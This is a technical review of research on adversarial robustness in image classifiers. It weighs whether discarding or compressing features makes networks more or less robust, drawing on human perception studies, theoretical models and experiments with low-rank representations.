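Human vision loses much detail away from the centre of gaze. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, asked whether robust networks discard similar information. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they started from noise and rebuilt photographs by matching their representations in an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Apart from matching errors, any difference between a photograph and its rebuilt version is information that the representation leaves out.

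Twelve observers kept their eyes on a central point while images appeared for 100 milliseconds. In one task they picked the odd one out of three images in the periphery. In the other, they saw an image at the centre of gaze and chose its match from two in the periphery.

The ordinary network's images bore no resemblance to the original photographs, and observers could tell the two apart almost perfectly at every distance from the centre of gaze. For the robust network's images, accuracy fell with distance and was near chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. Accuracy fell in much the same way for "texforms", which come from a model of peripheral vision that keeps the coarse layout and local texture of an image but scrambles the details. Harrington and Deza conclude that robust networks capture part of what peripheral vision does.

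The match with texforms is weaker evidence than it seems, because Harrington and Deza tuned the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust network's images. The contrast between the two networks doesn't depend on that tuning. Here too, representations of equal width keep different information: the robust network discards details that people also lose in the corner of the eye, while the ordinary one discards the animal that people can see. But the experiment can't show that people and robust networks use the same information to classify, because observers were telling images apart rather than naming them, and even the robust network's images look quite different from the originals at the centre of gaze.

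### Networks that ignore what people notice

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, study the failure in which a network's output stays the same although the content of the image has changed. If o(x) is the label that a person gives to image x, and G(x) is the network's answer, its class scores or one of its layers, then an invariance-based adversarial example x* satisfies

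$$o(x^*) \ne o(x), \qquad G(x^*) = G(x)$$

To produce such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. Its output has as many numbers as its input. On ImageNet, 1,000 of them are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network classified ImageNet images about as accurately as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. Gradient descent produced similar images for ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot run backwards.

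Jacobsen and colleagues blame the training objective. Let z_s be the class scores, z_n the ignored numbers and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reversible network loses nothing, so

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

Training increases the first term on the right. If fur alone predicts the label throughout the dataset, the scores can depend on fur alone. The second term is then zero, and also using the ears would not improve the training objective. The proposed remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, and to train the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes all the information about the label into the scores. A compression method that keeps just enough information to predict the labels would instead drop the ears.

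These images can differ from the originals by any amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) added a perturbation budget and human labellers, using the MNIST set of handwritten digits. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then moved the original towards it within the budget. They made 100 images this way for each type of attack, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new digit.

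| Change allowed | Automated attacks that changed the human label | Ordinary network agrees with the new label | Network adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (median 25) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The agreement figures cover only images that people relabelled, so some are based on a few dozen images or fewer. Still, all five robust networks in the comparison agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did under every type of change. Hand-made changes of up to 0.4 altered the human label in 88% of cases, far more often than automated ones did.

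Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the budget.

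### The trade-off between the two failures

The trade-off follows from using a simple norm to decide which perturbations are harmless. If ε* is the length of the shortest perturbation that makes people assign an image to a different class, there are usually longer perturbations that people disregard. A network that withstands only perturbations shorter than ε* can still fail on these. If training makes it withstand every perturbation up to some length above ε*, it must keep its old answer for at least one image that people now label differently. Avoiding both errors would require a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

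In one example, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph. The change has an ℓ2 length of 19, but random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

In their experiments, even digit classifiers trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended network. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports greater vulnerability in classifiers trained for robustness. Small rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem, but the robust networks remained more vulnerable than the undefended one.

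The human-labelling evidence comes from MNIST, where a budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Far fewer images probably change class at 8/255. Robust training can also reduce another kind of invariance. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that, when changes can be any size, it is hard to find images of different classes that a robust network scores nearly the same, while such images are common for ordinary networks. This fits Harrington and Deza's result, so the trade-off concerns classification decisions within a budget and does not make robust representations worse in general.

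### How much a representation may discard

If a representation gives the same vector to two images that people label differently, any classifier that receives only that vector must mislabel at least one of them. Compression can therefore safely remove only differences that people ignore when they assign labels. We can't fully identify these differences from the training data because it contains few images close to the boundary between classes.

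A simplified version of a model by Tramèr and colleagues shows how compression could go wrong while every usual measurement improves. In this model, the true class determines a coordinate x₁, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second coordinate, x₂, is either 1 or −1. It almost always has the same sign as x₁ in the dataset but is nearly unrelated to it elsewhere. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A representation that keeps only x₂ is therefore as compact as possible and has high clean and robust accuracy on the dataset, but it discards the only coordinate that defines the class. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST has a similar feature. The number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8, even after pixel changes of up to 0.4, though it has little to do with being an 8.

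Robust networks do not seem to classify images by the same differences that people use. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit. The four classifiers used to make the images matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other viewers matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores are low partly because people had to side with one classifier against the other, which forces the four scores to average 50%. Still, none of the four matched people's choices much better than the others did.

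This constraint does not apply to the results for 17 other robust classifiers. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people noticeably more often. Reznik and colleagues do not count the disagreement as a failure of robustness in the technical sense, because these images lie outside the small neighbourhoods that adversarial training covers.

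Clean and robust accuracy both use the original labels, so neither can show that a compressed network has discarded too much. Detecting this requires people to relabel the altered images, as they did for MNIST. Established methods measure how human responses vary with the size of a perturbation, but *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied them to large changes that leave a network's answer the same.

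## Mathematical arguments for and against discarding features

In a simple enough mathematical model, researchers can calculate exactly what a classifier gains or loses by ignoring a feature. They have used such models to argue both for and against discarding features. In one model, a classifier becomes robust by ignoring all but one of its inputs, while in another, a classifier is fragile because it uses too little of its input. The models differ in the attacker they assume and in what counts as discarding a feature.

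### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave the cleanest argument in favour. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and d weak features, which are Gaussian noise around a small multiple η of the label:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

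With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is therefore η√d = 3 standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. The average then has mean −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on it is right 0.1% of the time. The same attacker can't turn a strong feature of 1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its accuracy of 95%. Ignoring 10,000 of the 10,001 features therefore raises robust accuracy from 0.1% to 95% and lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points.

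Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. With p = 0.95, clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

The reason is that an accurate classifier must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. In clean data, they disagree on the 5% of inputs where the strong feature is wrong, and a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these. The attack reverses the weak features, so they now disagree with the strong feature on the 95% of inputs where it is right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from clean ones of the opposite class, so it follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs. On the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, both kinds of feature point to the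 wrong class, and a classifier that went against both would lose far more accuracy on clean data than it gained under attack.

In the model, no classifier can be both robust and more than 99% accurate, but such a classifier may exist for real images. Tsipras and colleagues mention the common view that people are such a classifier, but add that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, as the model would suggest. Clean accuracy was 92.20% after ordinary training, and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% after adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This drop can disappear when there are few training images, and on MNIST adversarial training then improved clean accuracy.

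Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, derives a similar loss of accuracy for a linear model with a numerical label. The label is the sum of a signal term, a nuisance term of strength ρ, and noise. Any predictor that ignores the nuisance has an expected squared error at least ρ² above the best possible. Because the nuisance helps predict the label in this model, step 4 can hold only approximately.

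### Which feature would compression keep?

Tsipras and colleagues also analysed training in their model, using a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises inputs that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. When η is at least 4/√d, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives a classifier that puts no weight on the weak features and has clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

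A weak feature with weight w adds η|w| to the score on average and lets an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε subtract ε|w|. When ε is 2η, the attacker can subtract twice what the feature adds on average, so the best weight is zero. Adversarial training therefore removes the fragile features here, as proponents of compression hope a smaller representation will. In the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, which had an ℓ2 attacker, adversarial training reduced the classifier's reliance on the fragile direction but did not eliminate it.

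A smaller representation trained without attacks would have the opposite effect in this model. Suppose the representation has a single unit and is trained for clean accuracy. Filling the unit with the strong feature gives 95% accuracy, and using the average of the weak features gives 99.9%. The best mixture of the two gives 99.95% on clean data but about 0.6% under the attack. The unit would therefore contain mostly fragile information, even though the representation could hardly be smaller. Step 3 thus fails in this model, although the model also shows why discarding features could help.

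A different selection rule, which ranks the original inputs by their individual correlation with the label and keeps the top one, would succeed because it keeps the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues tried this approach on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s, using ordinary training on only the pixels most correlated with the label. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than one adversarially trained on all of them.

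The robustness came from selection alone, which is encouraging. The rule works for single pixels because an ℓ∞ attacker can move each pixel by the same amount, so the pixels most strongly linked to the label are also the hardest to reverse. The rule can fail for the units of a deep network, which each combine many pixels. For example, a unit that averages the weak features predicts the label better than the strong feature does but is far easier to reverse.

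### The case that compression causes fragility

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. They argue that networks are fragile because they use only a small part of what distinguishes one class from another, so an attacker needs to change only that part. Gao and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. A short abstract of the same work has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

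Gao and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns d data points in d dimensions. Every coordinate is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and each point is its own class. They compare a linear network with the nearest-point classifier, which assigns an input to the class of the closest data point. They treat this classifier as optimal. Any two data points lie about √(2d) apart, so an attacker must move an input by about half that distance in ℓ2 norm to fool the nearest-point classifier. For d = 10,000, this is about 71. The network must fit the data exactly, with an output of 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. They prove that a change whose length doesn't grow with d is enough to fool the network. The network may therefore be less robust than the optimal classifier by a factor of about √d.

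The proof uses the QR decomposition, which writes the matrix of data points as a product X = QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. Each new direction is what remains of a data point after one subtracts its components along the earlier directions. R lists the coordinates of the data points along these directions, and everything below its diagonal is zero. The argument then runs as follows:

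1. The output for class d must be zero on the other d − 1 points, which between them span the first d − 1 directions.
2. The weight vector for class d must be perpendicular to all of those directions, so it lies along the last one.
3. The data point of class d has length of about √d, but its coordinate along the last direction, R_dd, has the size of a single normal draw, typically around 1.
4. The attacker removes this coordinate, which takes the output for class d from 1 to 0, and adjusts one more coordinate so that the output for class d − 1 rises to 1.

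The length of the whole change is at most |R_{d−1,d−1}| + |R_{d−1,d}| + |R_{dd}|, and none of the three terms grows with d.

Another theorem in the same paper covers two classes with exponentially many points. A random d-by-d matrix A maps each of the 2^d possible lists of d signs to an input, labeled by the last sign in its list. Points of opposite classes are still at least a constant times √d apart. A linear network that fits every point exactly must recover the last sign, which it can do only by projecting the input onto the last direction in the QR decomposition of A. A change of length 2R_dd along that direction reverses the network's outputs.

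Gao and colleagues also conclude from this theorem that removing the fragile component that the network uses from the data would be a mistake, because the optimal classifier uses it too, as part of the difference between the classes. A robust classifier, they argue, should use the rest of that difference as well. Springer and colleagues had similarly suggested that in real images a non-robust feature may be a small part of a robust one.

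### How much depends on the exact fit

In the theorem with d points, the demand for an exact fit matters more than the number of directions the network reads. The nearest-point classifier is itself linear in the input. The closest data point to x is the one with the highest score

$$x \cdot x_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_j\|^2$$

and a linear layer with one output and one constant term per class can compute these scores. So a network of the same simple kind can be as robust as the optimal classifier on this task, provided its outputs only have to rank the right class first. It gives up the requirement that every wrong class score exactly zero, and that requirement is what pushes each weight vector away from its own data point.

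A linear classifier chooses between two classes by projecting the input onto a single direction, the difference between the classes' weight vectors. This direction runs straight from one data point to the other in the nearest-point classifier, but nearly at right angles to that line in the exactly fitted network. Both classifiers reduce the input to one number, but only the nearest-point classifier is robust. "Compression" as Gao and colleagues use the term therefore refers mainly to the angle of this direction and has little to do with how many units a layer has.

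Another theorem does not require the exact-fit condition. An attacker can make a linear network score class j above class i with a change no longer than the input's projection onto the plane spanned by the two classes' weight vectors. If that plane is unrelated to the input, the projection is short and the network is fragile. If the weight vectors are the data points, the plane contains the input, the projection has length of about √d, and the theorem no longer implies any unusual fragility.

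For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues replace the weight vectors with gradients. Let x₂ be an input of class 2, x₁ the closest point of class 1, and g the network's score for class 2 minus its score for class 1. On the straight path from x₂ to x₁, the total change in g is

$$g(x_1) - g(x_2) = \int_0^{\|x_1 - x_2\|} \|\nabla g\| \cos\theta_\gamma \, d\gamma$$

where θ_γ is the angle between the gradient of g and the path at distance γ from x₂. An attacker instead follows the gradient downhill, so no part of each step is wasted. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the attacker achieves the same change in g over a distance of ‖x₁ − x₂‖ multiplied by the size of the average cosine. A gradient that points in a random direction has a cosine of around 1/√d, which gives the factor √d again. But the random direction is an assumption, and training could well produce gradients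 that line up better with the difference between the classes.

### Numerical checks

Gao and colleagues tested the two-class theorem with d = 12, which gives 4,096 points. In each run, they drew a random matrix, stretched all its columns but the last by a factor of five, and trained a linear network with 3,000 hidden units. They then compared the theory's prediction of the network's robustness, as a share of the optimal classifier's, with the share implied by the angle of the trained weights. In one run, the predicted share was 0.148 and the measured share was about 0.166. Over 18 runs, the predicted share averaged 0.3280 and the measured share averaged 0.3645.

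These 18 runs came from a batch of 50. Gao and colleagues kept the 20 that reached perfect training accuracy, then narrowed those to the 18 whose weights were close to the direction that an exact fit requires. The first filter probably favoured less fragile cases, because the expected share for a random matrix in 12 dimensions is about 0.24. The second filter makes agreement with the theory more likely. Ten runs that they list separately include one that this second filter would exclude. Its predicted share was 0.07 but its measured share was 0.78, and its trained weights were nearly perpendicular to the direction in the theorem. It also reached perfect training accuracy, so ordinary training sometimes finds a solution that the exact-fit condition rules out.

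They made similar comparisons for nonlinear networks. The measured share below is the length of the attack they found divided by the change they assume an optimal classifier could tolerate. For the linear test, the share is calculated from the angle of the weights instead.

| Test | Predicted share | Measured share | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, d = 12, average of 18 runs | 0.328 | 0.365 | 0.289 |
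| Nonlinear network, d = 17, averages for two classes | 0.153 and 0.150 | 0.155 and 0.146 | 0.243 |
| MNIST, five images | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.036 |
| ImageNet, four images | 0.035 to 0.081 | 0.061 to 0.083 | 0.002 |

The predictions mostly hold, but the factor √d does not apply to images. On MNIST, Gao and colleagues erased the upper-left stroke of a 7 until the network classified it as a 1, and took half the distance between the two images as the optimal classifier's tolerance. Attacks on the original 7 succeeded with changes between a quarter and four fifths of that size. Because the one-step attack may not find the smallest change, the true fractions may be lower, though probably not as low as the 0.036 that √d implies.

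For ImageNet, they paired photographs of English springers with the closest available photographs of Afghan hounds and attacked Inception-ResNet-v2, a large image classifier. The attacks needed changes of 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two dogs. The network is therefore fragile, but this share is 30 to 40 times what the factor √d would imply for its normal input of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. The comparison also overstates the optimal classifier's robustness, because the closest photograph of a hound differs from the springer in background, pose and lighting too, and a much shorter change could probably turn the picture into one of a hound.

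The assumption of a constant gradient fails on these photographs. Along the straight path from springer to hound, the cosine averaged only 0.001 to 0.003 in size, so if the gradient's length were constant, attacks would need less than 1% of the assumed tolerance. The predictions in the table come closer because Gao and colleagues weighted each cosine by the gradient's length at that point, and this length must vary a great deal along the path.

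These tests measure an angle and show that it is associated with short attacks, but none of them compresses a network to see whether it becomes more fragile. The association has to hold to some extent, because if the other class is far away in a straight line and the decision boundary is close by, the gradient usually can't point towards the other class. The cosine describes the fragility accurately, but it doesn't explain why training produces gradients at such angles, so "root cause" seems too strong.

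### The same features under two norms

One example reconciles much of the disagreement. Suppose each of d coordinates equals s for one class and −s for the other, and that one classifier adds up all the coordinates while another reads only one. For a linear classifier with weights w whose boundary passes through zero, the smallest change that moves an input x to the boundary has size |w·x|/‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm and |w·x|/‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of w.

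| Classifier | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up all d coordinates | s√d | s |
| Reads one coordinate | s | s |

With 100 coordinates, discarding 99 of them makes the classifier ten times easier to fool in ℓ2 norm and no easier in ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 attacker has to spread a limited total change over every coordinate that the classifier reads, so extra coordinates weaken the attack. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by the full amount, however many there are, so extra coordinates give no protection.

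When the coordinates carry signals of different strengths, the case for discarding weak features depends on whether the attacker is limited in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 margin is largest when the weights are proportional to the signals, which is a reason to keep every coordinate that has any signal. The ℓ∞ margin is largest when all the weight is on the strongest coordinate, which is a reason to discard the others, since weight on a weaker coordinate lowers the average signal per unit of weight.

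This reverses the verdict in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Their ℓ∞ attack of 2η looks small, but over 10,000 weak features it has an ℓ2 length of 6. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can shift the average of the weak features by only 0.015, half its distance from zero. The same attacker can put the whole budget into the strong feature and flip its sign. With the earlier values of p, d and η, the accuracies are as follows:

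| Classifier reads | Clean | ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ2 budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Against these ℓ2 attackers, discarding the weak features lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the attack's norm as well as its budget. A compression method that helps at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could easily have no effect or do harm at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

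The worked case also shows that a layer with few units can still read every coordinate. A single unit that sums all d coordinates has the full ℓ2 margin of s√d. More generally, if each of ten classes has one centre and the nearest centre decides the label, nine well-chosen directions are enough to make every comparison. A narrow layer therefore need not be fragile, as long as its directions span the differences between the class centres.

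This gets harder when a class has several distinct forms. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves for a particular two-layer setting that gradient descent tends to merge useful features, making each hidden unit's weight vector a weighted average of several of them. The resulting networks are fragile even though robust networks exist for the same data. To estimate the loss, suppose that a class consists of k clusters whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length r. A unit with a weight vector of length 1 responds to a centre with strength r if it is aligned with that centre, but responds to each centre with strength r/√k if it is aligned with their average. For nine clusters, merging makes the response three times weaker. A layer with fewer units than clusters can't avoid merging, a problem related to the interference between features in superposition.

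### Directions that the data do not use

Discarding directions is easiest to justify when the data never vary along them. The edge of an MNIST image is almost always black, and neighbouring pixels in any photograph tend to change together. Images therefore lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) and other works place adversarial examples just off this surface, where the training data do not constrain the network's output.

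Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved this for a flat surface in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Training changes only that layer's weights. The inputs have d coordinates and all lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ dimensions unused.

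Each step of gradient descent changes a unit's weight vector by some combination of training inputs. All of those lie in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector that is perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training. This has no effect on accuracy, because real inputs have nothing in those directions. An attacker can put something there. If k of the m hidden units are active for an input x₀, the gradient of the output N in the unused directions satisfies, with high probability,

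$$\left\|\Pi_{\perp} \nabla N(x_0)\right\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where Π_⊥ keeps only the part perpendicular to the data. For inputs of 784 values in a 32-dimensional subspace, with half the units active, the bound is 0.49. If the gradient stayed that large, a change of length 2 could reverse an output of 1, while an input with values around 1 has a length of about 28. The bound grows with the share of unused dimensions.

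A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also construct one. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the size of the perturbation depends on the input. The proof needs far more unused dimensions than hidden units (more than 60,000 for 100 hidden units), though they describe this as a limitation of their technique.

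In this setting, compressing every input by projecting it onto the data subspace before classification removes the part of an attack that lies outside the subspace. It leaves real inputs as they are, so clean accuracy can't change. Melamed and colleagues consider two other remedies, which shrink the leftover weights. One starts training from smaller random weights, and the other adds L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that makes unused ones decay. They tested smaller starting weights on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attackers then needed larger changes, both overall and outside the data subspace, but the change needed within the subspace stayed almost the same.

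The regularisation remedy may have a side effect in deeper networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay, a closely related penalty, lowered the effective dimension of image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and made their features overlap more.

Real images lie only approximately in a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and needed 98 directions to capture 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 to capture 95%. Both numbers are small compared with the 3,072 dimensions of each image, but the remaining directions still contain some variance, which may help to distinguish the classes.

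Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that if training runs long enough, the output hardly depends on the unused directions, because the useful weights keep growing while the leftover ones stay fixed. Melamed and colleagues' effect would then result from stopping early and starting from large random weights. Haldar and colleagues accept that this effect can play a part, because training always stops, but they think the main cause is different.

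In Haldar and colleagues' model, each cluster of data has a small random offset in the extra dimensions. A network trained to convergence uses these offsets because they are consistent within a cluster, although it could classify the data without them. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the ℓ∞ change needed for an attack shrinks toward zero. Haldar and colleagues infer that needlessly high image resolution makes networks more vulnerable. Their model supports the compression argument better than the flat-subspace model does, because the network relies on fragile directions that it doesn't need.

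In practice, removing low-variance directions has helped less than this would suggest. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that PCA does not improve robustness and offers an explanation. Suppose a classifier has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. Having a beak varies much less but separates the rest. A method that keeps only the direction of greatest variance would discard the beak, and the classifier could not separate the animals whose wing lengths overlap.

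Ordinary training makes this worse. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the direction with the greatest variance, so it progresses slowly in the others. If wing length has 100 times the variance of the beak feature, learning to use the beak takes very roughly 100 times as many steps. Training therefore tends to stop with a boundary that classifies the data correctly but relies too much on wings and passes close to many animals. Haldar and colleagues report large gains in robustness from much longer training and from second-order methods, which adjust the step size to each direction. Their remedy is to learn the low-variance feature properly, whereas PCA would remove it.

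Variance is the wrong criterion for choosing which features to discard because an attacker has to cross the gap between the classes, and a low-variance feature can still have a wide gap relative to the attack budget. The network's weights may be a better guide. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a trained network's parameters to find a subspace of input directions in which attacks should lie. Removing that subspace from the adversarial perturbations reduced their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%. The effect therefore depends on which directions are removed. However, this test modified existing perturbations, so an adaptive attack could still succeed.

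## Experiments that shrink a classifier's feature layer

Shah and colleagues tested their proposal on ordinary pretrained networks. They shrank the feature representation with several existing and new techniques, ran a range of popular attacks, and found that the smaller networks were more robust. The abstract of their five-page conference paper does not give the size of the improvement. The size matters a great deal for undefended networks because a strong attack leaves them with almost no robust accuracy, so a rise to 4% and a rise to 40% would both count as "more robust".

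Narrowing the feature layer is unlikely to improve robustness much by itself. A ten-class classifier compares ten weighted sums of the features, and this comparison depends on at most nine directions in feature space. Replacing the 512 features of a ResNet-18 with nine suitable weighted sums of them would make the layer 98% smaller, but the network would still give the same answer to every image, attacked or not. Any gain in robustness has to come from changing which directions the classifier uses or from changing the layers before it.

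### Pushing activations towards a subspace

Sanyal and colleagues changed the earlier layers. During training, their method uses an extra matrix W, which has as many rows and columns as the layer has units but a rank of at most r. For the representations a₁, …, aₙ of a batch of images, two terms join the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|W^{\top}(a_i+b)-(a_i+b)\right\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,1-\|a_i\|\,\big|$$

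The first term can be zero if the representations, after a shift by the learned vector b, all lie in a subspace of r dimensions, because some matrix of rank r then maps each of them to itself. Otherwise, gradient descent reduces the term by adjusting both W and the network. Every ten steps, an approximate calculation replaces W with the closest matrix of rank r. Networks also reduced the first term by shrinking all their activations towards zero, so the second term keeps each vector's length near 1. W is not used after training, so the finished network has the same layers as before.

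Limiting the rank of the weights would not have the same effect, because a ReLU can raise the rank of its inputs. The vectors (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) lie on one line. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns them into (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular. When Sanyal and colleagues forced the inputs to a ReLU layer down to rank 100, its outputs still had full rank.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with a penalty, with r = 100, on the layer before the classifier, which has 512 units in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. One ResNet-18 had a second penalty, with r = 500, on an earlier layer of 16,384 activations. Under 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy for ResNet-18 was 26.7% without a penalty, 31.3% with one and 37.6% with two. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 94.9%.

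The ResNet-50 result was far more dramatic. Robust accuracy rose from 31.0% to 78.5% with clean accuracy unchanged at 95.4%. Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% after adversarial training, also with 20 steps, so this would have been a remarkable defence. Sanyal and colleagues also attacked the low-rank network with perturbations made on an ordinary one, precisely because they were concerned about gradient masking:

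| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary ResNet-50, direct attack | Low-rank ResNet-50, direct attack | Low-rank ResNet-50, attack made on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10/255 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

The transferred attack, which did not use the network's own gradients, lowered accuracy much more than the direct attack, which did. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 20/255 also lowered accuracy under direct attack by only two percentage points. Both results are signs of gradient masking. The true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 56.8%, and probably much lower, because transferred attacks are usually weak.

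For ResNet-18, the direct PGD attack did more damage than the transferred one, as expected. A test with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, was less reassuring. Sanyal and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be, relative to the length of the image, before more than 99% of images were misclassified. The ordinary network needed 1.6%, and the low-rank network trained with one penalty needed 17%. But when the steps followed the ordinary network's gradients and stopped once the low-rank network was fooled, 4.7% was enough. So by this measure the penalty made the network about three times harder to fool, rather than ten.

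A threefold gain may still leave little robustness at the usual budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at half brightness has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, and the largest change within that budget has a length of 1.74, or about 6% of the image's. Assuming the percentages refer to ordinary pixel values, the attack fooled the low-rank network almost every time with changes that were, on average, shorter than this maximum. Some of these changes may have exceeded 8/255 at individual pixels, but the result still makes the 31.3% hard to believe. Sanyal and colleagues also found that an image misclassified midway through an attack can be classified correctly again after more steps, so checking only the result after a fixed number of steps overstates robustness.

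One penalty made ResNet-18 more robust to random noise. With strong noise on about 40% of pixels, its accuracy was 75.1% with the penalty and 57.7% without. Gradient masking can't explain the difference because random noise doesn't depend on gradients. However, random noise is much easier to withstand than an adversarial attack.

### Was it the lower rank?

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the gain to subspaces that avoid non-robust features. Their measurements give some reason to doubt that the number of dimensions was responsible. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 was easy to fool even though the activations before its classifier already had an effective dimension of about ten. The penalty removed the small amount of variance outside those dimensions, so the two networks were about equally compact by this measure.

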